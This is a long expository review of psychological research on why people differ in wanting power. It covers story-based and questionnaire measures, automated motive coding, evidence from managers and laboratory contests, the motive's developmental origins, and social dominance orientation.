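# Individual differences in the human power motive and their origins

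## What a power motive is and how psychologists measure it

The power motive is a lasting disposition to want power and find it rewarding. Psychologists have measured it since the 1950s and treat it as something people differ in, like sociability or intelligence. Schultheiss (2007), in *A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation*, describes a wide range, from people who strive to be visible and dominate others to people who care little for self-assertion and feel comfortable with a low profile.

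Suppose two colleagues, Anna and Ben, do the same job equally well. The post of department head falls vacant, and their manager encourages both of them to apply. Anna applies at once, and Ben declines. They are equally able, so ability can't explain the difference. A difference in power motive might, if Anna likes the thought of running the department and Ben doesn't. But Ben may have a sick parent at home, and Anna may need the money, so one decision is weak evidence of what either of them wants.

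Power helps with almost any goal, since money, authority and influence are as useful to a campaigner as to a car collector. Philosophers have generalised this idea to all capable agents and call it the instrumental convergence thesis. By this reasoning, Ben should want the job about as much as Anna does. Why, then, do equally capable people differ so much in seeking power?

### Wanting power, having it and behaving dominantly

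Power is the ability to influence or control other people, or the resources they depend on. Status is the respect and deference a person receives from others. *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) treats the two as separate bases of rank. For example, a tax inspector has power over people who may not respect the inspector. A retired scientist may be respected throughout a field without having any control over its people or resources.

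Some researchers want a narrower definition of power. Körner, Overbeck and Schütz (2025), in *Structuring hierarchy concepts*, reviewed 67 questionnaires on power, status and related ideas, and would reserve the word "power" for control over valued resources. On their account, both power and status lead to influence, but they differ in whether the other person goes along willingly. A boss who threatens to cut a budget uses power, while an expert whose advice people gladly follow has influence through status. The distinction is sensible, but researchers studying the motive rarely make it, and the broader sense of "power" fits their work better.

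Wanting power differs from having it. Ben may be the person everyone in the department consults, and have more influence than Anna, without ever having sought it. People can also want power without getting it. Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that cynical people want power more than others do. Yet among some 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years, the cynical ones were less likely to reach a leadership position.

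Questionnaires often mix having power with wanting it. Körner and colleagues point to an older scale that contains both "People take notice of what I say", which is about having influence, and "I think I would enjoy having authority over other people", which is about wanting it. This matters because the two can be linked to opposite outcomes. People who feel powerful tend to do well in romantic relationships, whereas a high need for power is associated with trouble in them. A scale that adds the two together may therefore show no link to how relationships go.

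The power motive is also different from domineering behaviour. Schultheiss and Köllner's *Implicit motives* (2021) defines the need for power as a capacity to take pleasure in having physical, mental or emotional impact on others, and notes that loud aggression is often a poor way to have that impact. It cites a study of conversations between members of an oppressed minority and members of the majority. Minority speakers with a high need for power made fewer demands and were warm and engaging, and their listeners remembered the messages better. So Anna may be the quiet one in meetings. A person may also bully colleagues for some other reason, such as fear. The cynics Stavrova studied wanted power more to avoid exploitation than to exploit anyone.

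Psychologists distinguish traits from motives. A trait is a habitual pattern in how someone thinks, feels and acts, and a motive is a stable reason why. *Implicit Motives as Determinants of Networking Behaviors* gives the example of a party, which an extravert may attend for the company and an introvert to find a job. Traits and motives both vary by degree. Everyone has some score on the power motive, and researchers compare people's scores.

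### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Researchers in this field often report the standard deviation, a measure of spread that is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in six score more than one standard deviation above it.

A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures go together. If the correlation between the power motive and rank at work were 0.2, people one standard deviation above average in the motive would be, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average in rank. The motive would be a weak guide to any one person's rank, because ranks among people with identical motive scores would still vary almost as much as in the whole population (the spread shrinks by a factor of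 √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98). Someone one standard deviation above average in the motive would have about a 58 per cent chance of an above-average rank, compared with 50 per cent for someone whose motive score is unknown.

It would be wrong to dismiss such a link, though. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call 0.2 a medium effect, and they cite a survey of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology in which the average was 0.19. The link between taking a drug like ibuprofen and relief from pain comes to 0.14; that between height and weight in American adults, to 0.44. They also recommend a simple conversion. Split people into a high and a low half on the motive, and on the outcome as well. With no correlation, half of the high scorers would land in the top half for rank. With a correlation of 0.2 the figure becomes 60 in 100,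 against 40 in 100 of the low scorers. (For measures that vary smoothly this is a little generous, and a footnote in the same paper gives a correction that brings the split to about 57 against 43.)

Funder and Ozer consider it misleading to square the correlation and report that it "explains only 4 per cent of the variance", as many writers do. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the payoff is twice as large, but squaring the correlations makes the dime look four times as important.

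Small effects can also add up. A baseball player's skill has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat, yet over the roughly 550 turns of a season it separates good players from poor ones. If a strong power motive slightly raises the odds that Anna speaks up, volunteers and applies whenever she has the chance, she may be far ahead of Ben after twenty years. Funder and Ozer warn that not every effect accumulates in this way, and only studies of whole careers can show whether the effects of the power motive do.

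Wanting power appears to be distinct from having it, though the two are correlated. Körner and colleagues gave several power questionnaires to 778 adults, most of them British and employed. The answers fell into three clusters: feeling able to influence others, wanting power, and controlling resources at work. Wanting power correlated at 0.35 with felt influence and at 0.51 with control over resources. Both correlations are strong by the standards of the field, but far weaker than one would expect if the three clusters measured the same thing. People who want control may be more likely to seek and gain it, or having control may make them want it more. A single round of questionnaires can't distinguish these explanations.

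### Stories, questionnaires and other people's eyes

There are broadly three ways to find out how much someone wants power, and they don't agree with one another.

One method is to have people write stories. In the Picture Story Exercise, participants write short stories about four to eight pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger or a couple in a nightclub, and trained coders count the passages in which a character tries to affect other people. The idea is that people have poor insight into what drives them, so what they imagine is a better guide than what they report. Psychologists call a motive inferred this way *implicit*. The scores are not very stable. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, scores from two sets of stories by the same people correlate at 0.71 when the sets are written a day apart, 0.52 a month apart and 0.37 a year apart. Other data gave 0.55 over eight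 months, which is still on the low side for a disposition that is supposed to last.

Psychologists can instead use a questionnaire, on which people rate how far they agree with statements about wanting authority, influence or control. They call a motive reported this way *explicit*. Questionnaires are cheap and much more consistent, but they depend on respondents' self-knowledge and honesty.

The two methods show no detectable link in how they rank people's power motives. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with a total of 6,151 people, covering the motives for achievement, affiliation (close and friendly relations) and power. For power, the correlation between stories and self-report was 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.13. At that correlation, nearly half of all people would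 score above the middle on one measure and below it on the other.

Noise in the story scores explains part of the weak correlation between stories and questionnaires, but it can't explain all of it. If the two measured the same thing, they should correlate at about 0.65 even when the story measure correlates at only 0.60 with itself a week later and the questionnaire's reliability is only 0.70, the customary minimum. To test whether the difference in format was responsible, Schultheiss and several co-workers wrote a questionnaire around the same pictures, with items that matched the themes coders look for in the stories. Its scores agreed with those from ordinary questionnaires but not with the story scores.

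Concealment could also lower the correlation, because wanting power is not quite respectable and people who know they want it may deny it on a questionnaire. Köllner and Schultheiss had predicted a weaker link for power for this reason. But the correlations for achievement and affiliation, which people have little reason to hide, were only 0.14 and 0.12, so embarrassment can account for very little of the gap.

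In 1989, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues argued that people have two separate motive systems, one that responds emotionally to certain experiences and one made up of their conscious goals and self-image. Schultheiss and Köllner share this view. Story-based measures and questionnaires tend to predict different things, which supports it. In one experiment on persuasion, the need for power that coders found in people's stories predicted their gestures, facial expressions and fluency, but not the arguments they made. Questionnaires better predict what people choose and declare. Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss (2013), in *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, likewise found that the self-reported motives of 309 Americans and Germans matched their personal goals, but that neither matched the motives in their stories.

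Critics say the stories may not measure any one thing well. Körner and colleagues observe that the coding themes mix power with prestige, status and dominance, so it is unclear which of these a high score reflects. This criticism seems fair. It does not invalidate the experiments in which a high score predicted behaviour, but it means that "people high in the power motive" can be two quite different groups, depending on who measured them.

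The remaining approach is to observe people's choices or ask others to rate them, instead of relying on their own words. In group studies, members often rate one another's influence or standing, which avoids self-flattery. But these ratings mostly measure how much influence a person has, and only indirectly how much the person wants. Choices are a more direct measure of the motive. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* had about fifty people choose between candidates for leader. Those with a high need for power, as coders scored it from stories, favoured candidates who would help them gain influence, while the self-reported power motive did not predict their choices. This counts against the rule that questionnaires predict choices and stories predict everything else, which Schultheiss and Köllner themselves call too coarse. The study is small,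 though, and real choices are hard to interpret, as Ben's is, because someone may refuse a promotion out of a weak motive or because a parent is sick.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Much of the evidence on who seeks power comes from research on related constructs, each with a different object.

| Construct | What it concerns | Usual method | A high scorer, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for power (nPower) | Impact on other people | Coded stories | Enjoys persuading, impressing, helping or alarming others |
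| Social dominance orientation (SDO) | The ranking of social groups | Questionnaire | Prefers a society in which some groups stand above others |
| Dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy) | Exploiting others | Questionnaire | Feels superior, manipulates people or lacks remorse |
| Dominance and prestige | The route to rank | Ratings by oneself and by others | Rises through intimidation (dominance) or through skills that others admire (prestige) |

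Because these traits concern different things, a person can easily be high on one and low on another. A civil rights campaigner who loves moving a crowd and detests the ranking of groups would have a high need for power and a low SDO. Someone else may think it right and natural that some groups stand above others but have no wish to lead anyone. A swindler may exploit people for money and take no interest in rank.

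The wish for power itself includes different motives. Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, distinguish a dominance motive (the desire to coerce others), a prestige motive (the desire for their admiration), and a leadership motive (the desire to take responsibility for a group). All three relate strongly to a common desire for power. In their studies, however, the dominance motive was associated with anger and verbal aggression and the leadership motive with helping, and only the leadership motive predicted a higher rank at work. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Power motives, personality correlates, and leadership outcomes*, have since examined how the three motives combine into different profiles within individuals. Stavrova's cynics have an uneven profile, scoring high on the dominance motive but not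 on the prestige or leadership motives.

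## The implicit need for power

The need for power (nPower) is the only one of the four constructs that researchers do not measure by self-report. Trained coders infer it from the stories people tell, so findings about what it predicts are meaningful only if those inferences are valid.

### From Murray's pictures to Winter's manual

In the 1930s the American psychologist Henry Murray drew up a list of basic human needs, including one for dominance, and helped devise the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people tell stories about ambiguous pictures. Murray interpreted the stories using psychoanalytic theory, which left much to the interpreter's judgment.

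In the late 1940s McClelland and another American psychologist, John Atkinson, replaced the theory with an experiment. They aroused a need in one group of people, left a second group alone, and had both groups write stories. They put any theme that came up more often in the aroused group into a scoring manual. As *Implicit motives: Current topics and future directions* (Schultheiss, Rösch, Rawolle and colleagues, 2010) explains, the whole method assumes that if a person's stories are full of these themes when nobody has aroused the need, the need is chronically active in that person.

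Schultheiss recounts how others extended the method to power. In 1957 Joseph Veroff compared stories by candidates in student elections with stories by students who weren't running. In 1972 James Uleman did the same with students who played the powerful role of experimenter and students who served as participants. David Winter had people listen to either charismatic speeches or neutral travel reports, and in 1973 he merged the themes from all this work into one scoring system. Researchers still use his later revisions.

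Veroff's comparison is the weakest because the candidates had chosen to run. Their stories may reflect the sort of person who runs for office as well as the excitement of an election. Uleman and Winter decided which participants had which experience, so their results are easier to interpret.

Later experiments repeated the effect with other material. In the 1970s Robert Steele played people inspirational speeches, including Churchill's on Dunkirk, and their stories then contained more power themes than those of people who heard travel tapes or a tape about achievement. Schultheiss and colleagues got the same result by showing scenes of ruthless ambition from *The Godfather Part II* instead of a documentary. Steele also found that power scores after the speeches correlated at 0.71 with the rise in adrenaline, and among the men who watched the film, changes in testosterone and in power themes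 correlated at 0.86. These correlations are suspiciously high, because a measure as noisy as the story scores should rarely correlate so strongly with anything, and small groups often produce such figures by chance.

Still, these experiments provide evidence for the story method that most questionnaires lack. Schultheiss and Köllner argue that a valid measure has to change when the thing it measures changes, and that motive researchers built this test in from the start. I would not conclude from this alone that the method measures a lasting disposition. It can also show whose need for power is usually strong, but only if each person is tested several times.

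### Scoring one story

Winter's system counts a power image whenever a character takes forceful action; gives unsolicited help or advice; tries to control what others do; tries to persuade, bribe or argue with someone; tries to impress someone or the wider world; stirs up strong emotions in others without sharing them; or cares about reputation and prestige.

Suppose Anna sees the picture of a ship's captain talking to a passenger and writes six sentences.

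| Anna's sentence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The captain has sailed this route for thirty years. | None | Background |
| A passenger demands to go ashore early, but the captain talks him out of it. | Power | Persuasion |
| Fog is coming in from the north. | None | Nobody acts on anyone |
| The captain notices the man shivering and fetches him a coat. | Power | Help that nobody asked for |
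| They find that they grew up on the same street, and they talk happily until midnight. | Affiliation | Friendly contact, with no attempt at influence |
| Back home, the passenger tells everyone that the famous captain dined with him. | Power | Concern with prestige |

Anna's story has three power images in about 70 words. (The passenger's demand is also a power image, but a sentence scores only once for each motive.) People who write more have more chances to score, so researchers adjust the total for length.

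Coders count the coat, though it may look like plain kindness, because the captain acts on another person without an invitation, and the motive is a need for impact, which includes benign impact. Anna's score also illustrates the complaint of Körner and colleagues about mixed themes. Her three points come from persuasion, kindness and a taste for celebrity, but the total does not distinguish between them, and someone else could reach the same score with three threats.

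### How well coders and computers agree

Coders must reach 85 per cent agreement with an expert's scoring of practice material before they score real stories, and after that they agree with one another fairly well. Nilsson and colleagues (2025) gathered published figures for agreement between individual coders in a supplement to *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.75 for power, 0.81 for achievement and 0.82 for affiliation, so power is the hardest of the three to score.

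Scoring by hand is also slow, and programmers have tried to automate it since the 1960s. Most early programs counted words from a dictionary and largely failed, because whether a sentence contains a power image seldom depends on any single word. Language models do much better. Nilsson and colleagues trained one on 85,028 sentences that human coders had already scored. On stories new to the program, its power scores for each person agreed with the human scores at 0.87. It also reproduced the results of two classic arousal experiments. Three new coders rescored sentences on which the program and the original coders strongly disagreed, and they agreed with the program in 85 per cent of cases.

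A harder test gave weaker results. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026) tested three programs, including its author's own, on 1,358 practice sentences from Winter's manual. Human trainees need about 0.85 agreement with the expert scoring on these sentences. For power, the author's program, which *Motivational Computing* (2026) describes as trained on more than 350,000 sentences, had a correlation of 0.78 with the expert scoring. The correlation was 0.65 for the program by Nilsson and colleagues and 0.61 for the Automated Motive Coder, which its makers describe as comparable to expert coders in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*. Nilsson's program found 147 of the 189 sentences the experts had scored for power, but it also flagged 83 others.

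Some sentences are hard for any scorer. In one practice sentence, the narrator and a woman laugh about the time she pushed the narrator through the ice on a river. The manual scores it for both power and affiliation. Only the developer's program scored it for both, and Nilsson's scored it for neither.

Many errors on single sentences cancel out when the program adds up the scores for all of one person's stories, so the programs look sound for comparing groups of people. But they learn from human coders, so they reproduce any flaws in the coding categories.

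### What the scores leave in doubt

The scores' instability over time is a bigger worry than disagreement between coders. People are also inconsistent within a session, and may fill one story with power themes and leave them out of the next. This would be a serious flaw in a questionnaire, but Atkinson and a colleague argued that a need subsides once expressed, as hunger does after a meal. Tests of this idea have given mixed results.

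Schultheiss and two co-workers offer a simpler explanation, that each person's motive responds to particular situations. They found that people's pattern of scores across individual pictures stayed moderately stable over two weeks, even though the pictures came in a new random order. Other researchers found the same in two larger samples over 18 months. If this explanation is right, Anna may want influence at work and care little about it at home, and her total score partly depends on which pictures the psychologist chose.

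nPower has a near-zero correlation with the power motive that people report. Köllner and Schultheiss found that, across all three motives, the correlation between stories and questionnaires was stronger in older studies and was indistinguishable from zero by about 2000. They suspect that early researchers wanted a cheap questionnaire to replace the stories and published only the studies in which the two agreed. After McClelland's group argued in 1989 that the two kinds of motive were independent, studies that found no agreement became publishable. Later studies could be biased in the opposite direction if findings of agreement became harder to publish, but Köllner and Schultheiss doubt that journals would have rejected them.

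Schultheiss and Köllner interpret the gap as a lack of self-knowledge, but a sceptic can argue that the stories measure something other than a power motive. In *Implicit Motives in Childhood and Adolescence*, Kerpen (2025) mentions a reviewer who rejected one of her studies because he distrusted the whole method.

The dispute therefore turns on whether the story scores predict the things that a wish for power ought to predict.

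### Managers and presidents

The best-known evidence comes from the American telephone company AT&T. New managers there wrote stories when they joined, and in 1982 McClelland and Richard Boyatzis reported how far they had risen after eight and after sixteen years. Those in non-technical jobs tended to rise further if their stories showed a fairly high nPower, a low need for affiliation, and high "activity inhibition", which coders measure by counting negations such as "not". McClelland read the negations as a sign of self-restraint and called the combination the *leadership motive pattern*. The pattern did not predict promotion among managers with engineering responsibilities.

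The managers wrote their stories years before their promotions, so success can't have produced the scores. A study this long could also show whether small advantages accumulate over a career. But it was the combination that predicted promotion, so the result doesn't show that people high in nPower get promoted in general. The part about affiliation may also be out of date. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, more recent studies suggest that a need for affiliation now helps managers, perhaps because managers are now expected to pay more attention to people.

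Power-motivated managers have weaknesses too. In experiments they were more open to flattery from subordinates, and they favoured decision-making that gave subordinates little say.

Because politicians rarely write stories for psychologists, Winter applied the scoring system to the inaugural speeches of US presidents. Presidents whose speeches contained more power imagery were more likely to lead the country into war, to be assassinated, and to be called "great" by historians.

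I find this much less convincing than the study of managers. There have been fewer than fifty presidents, and assassins have killed only four. Speechwriters work on inaugural addresses, and a president who takes office in dangerous times has reason to talk about strength whatever his motives. Winter himself found that power imagery in political documents rises and falls with the course of international crises. That is useful for predicting wars, but it suggests that such texts reflect events as well as the leader's personality.

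People high in nPower place riskier bets when others are watching, buy more extravagant cars, and like jobs in which they can teach. Researchers have also linked the motive to heavy drinking and violence towards partners. In the persuasion experiment, nPower predicted gestures and fluency. According to the 2008 edition of Schultheiss's handbook chapter, judges who watched the videos also rated high scorers as more persuasive and competent, but no more assertive and no less friendly.

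### Contests in the laboratory

The most direct evidence that power is rewarding to high scorers comes from rigged competitions. In a series of studies, Schultheiss and co-workers had pairs of people of the same sex compete at a task that involved repeating a complicated sequence of movements, and fixed the results so that one person in each pair won most rounds. They measured hormones in saliva before and after the contest, then tested how well each person had learned the sequence. The participants didn't know there was a sequence to learn, so they could not have been trying harder to learn it.

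nPower predicted the learning. Among winners, people with a higher nPower learned the sequence better, and among losers they learned it worse. The effect was about the same size in men and women. This is what one would expect if winning works as a reward for these people and losing as a punishment, because reward strengthens whatever a person was doing at the time.

In three studies of young men in the United States and Germany, nPower predicted a rise in testosterone 15 to 20 minutes after a victory and a fall after a defeat. In women, nPower predicted a rise in testosterone whether they won or lost (a correlation of 0.29). But oestradiol, another sex hormone, rose in power-motivated women who won and fell in those who lost, and the difference was still there a day later. In two other studies, losing raised the stress hormone cortisol in people high in nPower but not in people low in it.

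Schultheiss suggests that testosterone produces the reward, since animals learn to return to places where they have received it. Support for this is patchy. In one study of men, the change in testosterone accounted for winners' better learning, and in another it accounted for losers' worse learning, but neither found both. The learning results are more solid, although they too come mostly from one group of researchers.

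Schultheiss and Köllner report that low scorers in these contests showed the opposite pattern, learning worse after beating an opponent and better after being beaten. The earlier review by Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues says only that low scorers did not respond as high scorers did. If Schultheiss and Köllner are right, some people find power over others unpleasant, and Ben might turn down the job of department head even if it involved no extra work.

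### Personal and socialized power

In 1970 McClelland distinguished two "faces" of power. A person with a *personalized* power motive wants to dominate others for his own satisfaction, while someone with a *socialized* one wants to influence people for their benefit or for the good of a group. (Suessenbach and colleagues use questionnaires to draw a related line between the dominance and leadership motives, and some people may want power mainly so that nobody else has power over them.)

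For a long time, researchers tried to separate two forms of the need for power by counting the negations in people's stories. Among people who score high on the need for power, those who use many negations tend to seek influence in subtler and more considerate ways, while those who use few tend to be more blunt and self-centred. This count, called activity inhibition, is the third component of the leadership motive pattern, but it is still unclear what it measures. In 2008 Schultheiss described it as a sign that the right half of the brain is more engaged under stress. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he now has a German research grant to find out whether it is a valid marker of executive functions, the mental abilities that people use to control their own behaviour.

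*The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership* (Friederichs, Waldenmeier and Baumann, 2023) takes another approach and looks directly at self-regulation in 383 executives, whose average age was 44. The executives looked at fifteen pictures and briefly described what a character was doing and feeling. Coders decided whether each answer was about power and, if so, how the character went about it. A character who wants to help someone because that is her nature counts as prosocial, and one who berates someone and feels superior counts as dominant. The executives also answered a questionnaire on how readily they get started on decisions and tasks, which the researchers treat as a measure of how well people can manage their own emotions.

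Executives who scored higher on self-regulation gave slightly more prosocial answers (a correlation of 0.14). By Funder and Ozer's conversion, 57 in 100 of the better self-regulators would be in the top half for prosocial answers, against 43 in 100 of the others. Self-regulation had almost no link with the total number of power answers (0.04), which fits the idea that it steers the power motive without strengthening it. It also had no reliable link with dominant answers (−0.08), which were more than twice as common as prosocial ones.

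These executives took the tests once, so the study can't show which came first. Some experimental evidence suggests that self-regulation is the cause. In earlier studies, Baumann and Julius Kuhl trained people in self-regulation and found that their answers became more self-regulated, especially among those who had done poorly at first. But the studies combined achievement, affiliation and power, so the effect on prosocial power is uncertain.

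Another problem is that Friederichs and colleagues used the Operant Motive Test rather than the Picture Story Exercise. Schultheiss and Köllner point out that nobody has checked the Operant Motive Test with arousal experiments, and that its scores do not agree with scores from the Picture Story Exercise. Schultheiss (2021), in a commentary on *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, raises a similar objection to tests in which people mark statements about pictures as true or false. The prosocial executives may therefore not be the people whom Winter's system would score as high in nPower. The link between self-regulation and helping is plausible but small, and it is not yet well established for nPower itself.

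### Where the motive comes from

In the 1950s, researchers interviewed American mothers about how they were bringing up their five-year-olds. In 1983 McClelland and David Pilon reported on the motives of some of those children, based on stories they had written as adults, 26 or 27 years after the interviews. Those with higher nPower tended to have mothers who had tolerated sexual and aggressive behaviour. McClelland and Pilon's explanation was that a child who gets his way by hitting or shouting, and goes unpunished, learns that having an effect on people feels good.

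The follow-up was impressively long, and the mothers gave their answers long before anyone knew how the children would turn out. But McClelland and Pilon compared a range of child-rearing practices with three motives, and with so many comparisons some links will turn up by chance, so the result needed to be replicated.

Kerpen's dissertation is the closest thing to one. She and her colleagues studied 66 German children, first at age six or seven and again about three and a half years later. The children told their stories aloud because some could not yet write well. One parent, usually the mother, filled in a parenting questionnaire at the first visit. Children whose parents gave more authoritarian answers (strict control, little warmth, harsh punishment) had lower nPower at the second visit, but only if the children saw their parents as moderately or highly controlling. Warm parenting made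 no detectable difference.

The direction of this result matches McClelland and Pilon's, which is encouraging because the two studies used different measures of parenting and tested people at very different ages. But with 66 children, the study would detect a true correlation of 0.2 between parenting and nPower only about one time in three. Kerpen calculated an 85 per cent chance of detecting an effect, but she assumed one equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, more than twice the average in social and personality psychology. Detecting effects that hold only for some of the children would take an even larger sample. The pandemic reduced the sample, because many of the 120 families who had agreed to further contact stayed away.

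Biology may set the starting point for nPower. Schultheiss and co-workers found that nPower in young adults is associated with the ratio of index to ring finger length, which they treat as a trace of exposure to hormones before birth. Köllner and colleagues build on this with a "growth-and-prune" model, in which hormones in the womb set the initial strength of the motive and parents then either tolerate the child's attempts to influence people or cut them back. Later experience shapes how people express the motive. Winter found that power-motivated people who grew up with younger siblings were more likely to express it responsibly, for instance by holding office. The model is reasonable, but finger length is a very indirect measure of hormones, and researchers have not followed children from birth to see whether the whole sequence occurs.

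None of these studies can separate upbringing from inheritance. Parents give their children genes as well as rules, and the same genes might make a mother permissive about aggression and her son keen on influence, even if her rules had no effect on him. Researchers usually separate the two by comparing identical with fraternal twins.

There appears to be no twin study of nPower. Schultheiss and Köllner cite none in their review of the motive's origins, Kerpen cites none in hers, and none is among the papers that Schultheiss lists from the past decade or so. This is a large gap for a motive that psychologists have studied since the 1950s. The labour of scoring thousands of stories by hand is probably part of the reason.

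Scoring by computer could remove that obstacle, but the scores would still be unstable. When the same person writes stories a month apart, the two scores correlate at only 0.52, and identical twins are unlikely to resemble each other more closely than that. In a twin study with one writing session per person, about half of the differences in nPower would therefore appear to come from individual environment, however strong the influence of genes. Researchers would need several sessions from each twin to reduce this error.

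## Social dominance orientation and where it comes from

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is much easier to measure than the need for power because people can report it on a short questionnaire. One New Zealand project has put the questions to tens of thousands of adults over more than a decade. But SDO concerns power between groups, so a high score may be weak evidence that someone wants to be in charge.

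### What the questionnaire covers

Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues (1994), in *Social Dominance Orientation*, introduced SDO as a person's degree of preference for inequality among social groups. It is part of their wider social dominance theory, which starts from the observation that some groups stand above others in every kind of society, even among hunter-gatherers (Sidanius et al., 2016, *Explorations in the Psychology of Oppression*). According to the theory, these hierarchies last because most people accept ideas that justify them, such as racism or the belief that the poor are poor because they are lazy. Other ideas, such as universal human rights, weaken hierarchies. In the theory, differences in SDO explain why some people favor ideas that justify hierarchy and others favor ideas that weaken it.

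Pratto's team tested more than 70 statements for the questionnaire and kept 14, half favouring inequality and half favouring equality. Respondents rate each one from 1 to 7. Typical statements from this scale and its successors are that some groups are simply inferior, that it is fine for some groups to have better chances in life, and that society should become more equal.

The team gave the social dominance orientation (SDO) scale to 1,952 Californian students in 13 samples. Average scores ran from 2.3 to 3.1, well below the neutral point of 4. Adults outside universities answer similarly. In *People and the Place*, Zubielevitch, Cheung and colleagues found averages of 2.1 and 2.5 in two groups of New Zealand workers, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9. Even a worker one standard deviation above average leaned against group inequality. People described as high in SDO are therefore usually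 lukewarm about equality and only occasionally keen on domination.

SDO scores are much more stable over time than story-based scores for the need for power. When 25 students answered the SDO scale twice, three months apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81. The correlation was 0.84 among 46 men retested after up to eight months, but the researchers had picked men with extremely high or low scores, which tends to inflate a correlation.

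SDO correlated strongly with anti-Black racism (0.55), nationalism (0.54) and sexism (0.47), and negatively with support for social programmes (−0.47). Some of these correlations explain little because the questions are nearly the same. A person who has just disagreed that groups should be equal will probably oppose policies that make them more equal.

A better test is whether SDO predicts opinions on events that haven't happened yet. In late September 1991, a group of Stanford students filled in the scale. The public then learned that Anita Hill had accused Clarence Thomas, a Black conservative nominated to the US Supreme Court, of sexually harassing her when she worked for him. The Senate confirmed Thomas three weeks after the survey, and the researchers telephoned 149 of the students within two days of the vote. Those with higher SDO were less pleased that the president had chosen a Black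 judge (−0.20), but more in favour of confirming Thomas (0.22) and less inclined to believe Hill (−0.26). These correlations are medium-sized by Funder and Ozer's standards.

People who scored high on SDO were more willing to support wars for national dominance (0.31) but less willing to support wars for humanitarian reasons (−0.41), so SDO is also not a general preference for force.

### Domination and opposition to equality

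For two decades most researchers treated SDO as one thing. *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015) divides it into support for *domination*, in which powerful groups actively hold others down, and *anti-egalitarianism*, or opposition to making groups more equal.

Earlier scales could not properly separate the two. In the version most researchers used, every statement about domination favoured hierarchy and every statement about equality opposed it. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and that alone would make the statements fall into two clusters. The new scale, SDO7, has four statements favouring hierarchy and four opposing it on each topic. The table paraphrases one of each kind, drawing mostly on Ho and colleagues' item list, *SDO7 Scale 16 items* (2015).

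| | Worded in favour of hierarchy | Worded against hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Some groups have to stay in their place | It is a bad principle for one group to dominate |
| Anti-egalitarianism | Trying to make groups equal is unjust | Every group should get the same chance to succeed |

The two parts of social dominance orientation (SDO), support for domination and anti-egalitarianism, remained distinct after the wording was balanced. Support for domination better predicts open racism, approval of the persecution of immigrants, and outright denial that members of other groups are fully human. Anti-egalitarianism predicts political conservatism in the United States and opposition to affirmative action better than support for domination does. Someone who objects to redistribution on grounds of economic efficiency can therefore score fairly high on SDO overall without wanting to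 see anyone oppressed.

### One's group on top, and oneself on top

In 1994 Pratto and colleagues defined SDO both as a preference for inequality between groups and as a wish for one's own group to be superior. These are nearly the same for members of a dominant group, but they conflict for members of a disadvantaged group.

Researchers using the older scale had found that African Americans who identified strongly with their group scored higher on the domination items, which looks like a wish for their own group to rise. Ho and colleagues suspected that the wording caused this, since some items could be read as being about one's own group. When they removed those items, African Americans who identified strongly with their group scored lower, including in a nationally representative sample. This supports the view that SDO is a preference for hierarchy in general, whichever group it favours.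 Among white Americans, it is harder to tell this preference from a wish for their own group to dominate, because the existing hierarchy favours them.

Wanting power for oneself is also distinct from SDO, since someone can favour ranked groups without wishing to lead anyone. Members of a dominant group have advantages over outsiders without having to rise within it, so SDO could even substitute for personal ambition.

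Pratto and colleagues tested whether social dominance orientation (SDO) is distinct from personal dominance, using two established questionnaires that cover confidence, forcefulness and efforts to direct other people. Across five samples, SDO's average correlations with the two questionnaires were 0.03 and −0.01, though single samples ranged from −0.17 to 0.24. The researchers concluded that SDO is not a desire for leadership.

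The conclusion is probably right, but those questionnaires measure assertiveness as well as the desire for control, and Körner and colleagues have shown that mixing the two can hide a link. A scale that measured only the wish for power might reveal a modest one. There is also an indirect link through careers. Among students at San José State University, those who planned to go into law, policing, politics or business averaged 2.88 on SDO, compared with 2.28 for those who planned to go into social work or counselling. Law and politics offer a good deal of personal power, but the study grouped careers by whose interests they serve, so the comparison can't show that high scorers chose their careers for the power.

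### The world as a competitive jungle

In 2001 the New Zealand psychologist John Duckitt proposed the most influential account of where SDO comes from. He called it a dual-process model because it explains two attitudes, SDO and *right-wing authoritarianism*. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to established authorities, aggression towards people who break the rules, and attachment to conventional values.

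| Step | Path to SDO | Path to right-wing authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Parents show little affection | Parents punish |
| Personality | Tough-minded | Conforming |
| View of the world | A ruthless competition | A dangerous and threatening place |
| Goal | Dominance and superiority for the group | Security, order and conformity |

The path to SDO begins with a child who gets little warmth and grows up tough-minded, with little sympathy for others. In the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, this is low agreeableness. Such a person tends to see social life as a jungle in which the strong take what they can and the weak lose. In such a world it makes sense to want one's own side to win, so the person comes to favour group dominance.

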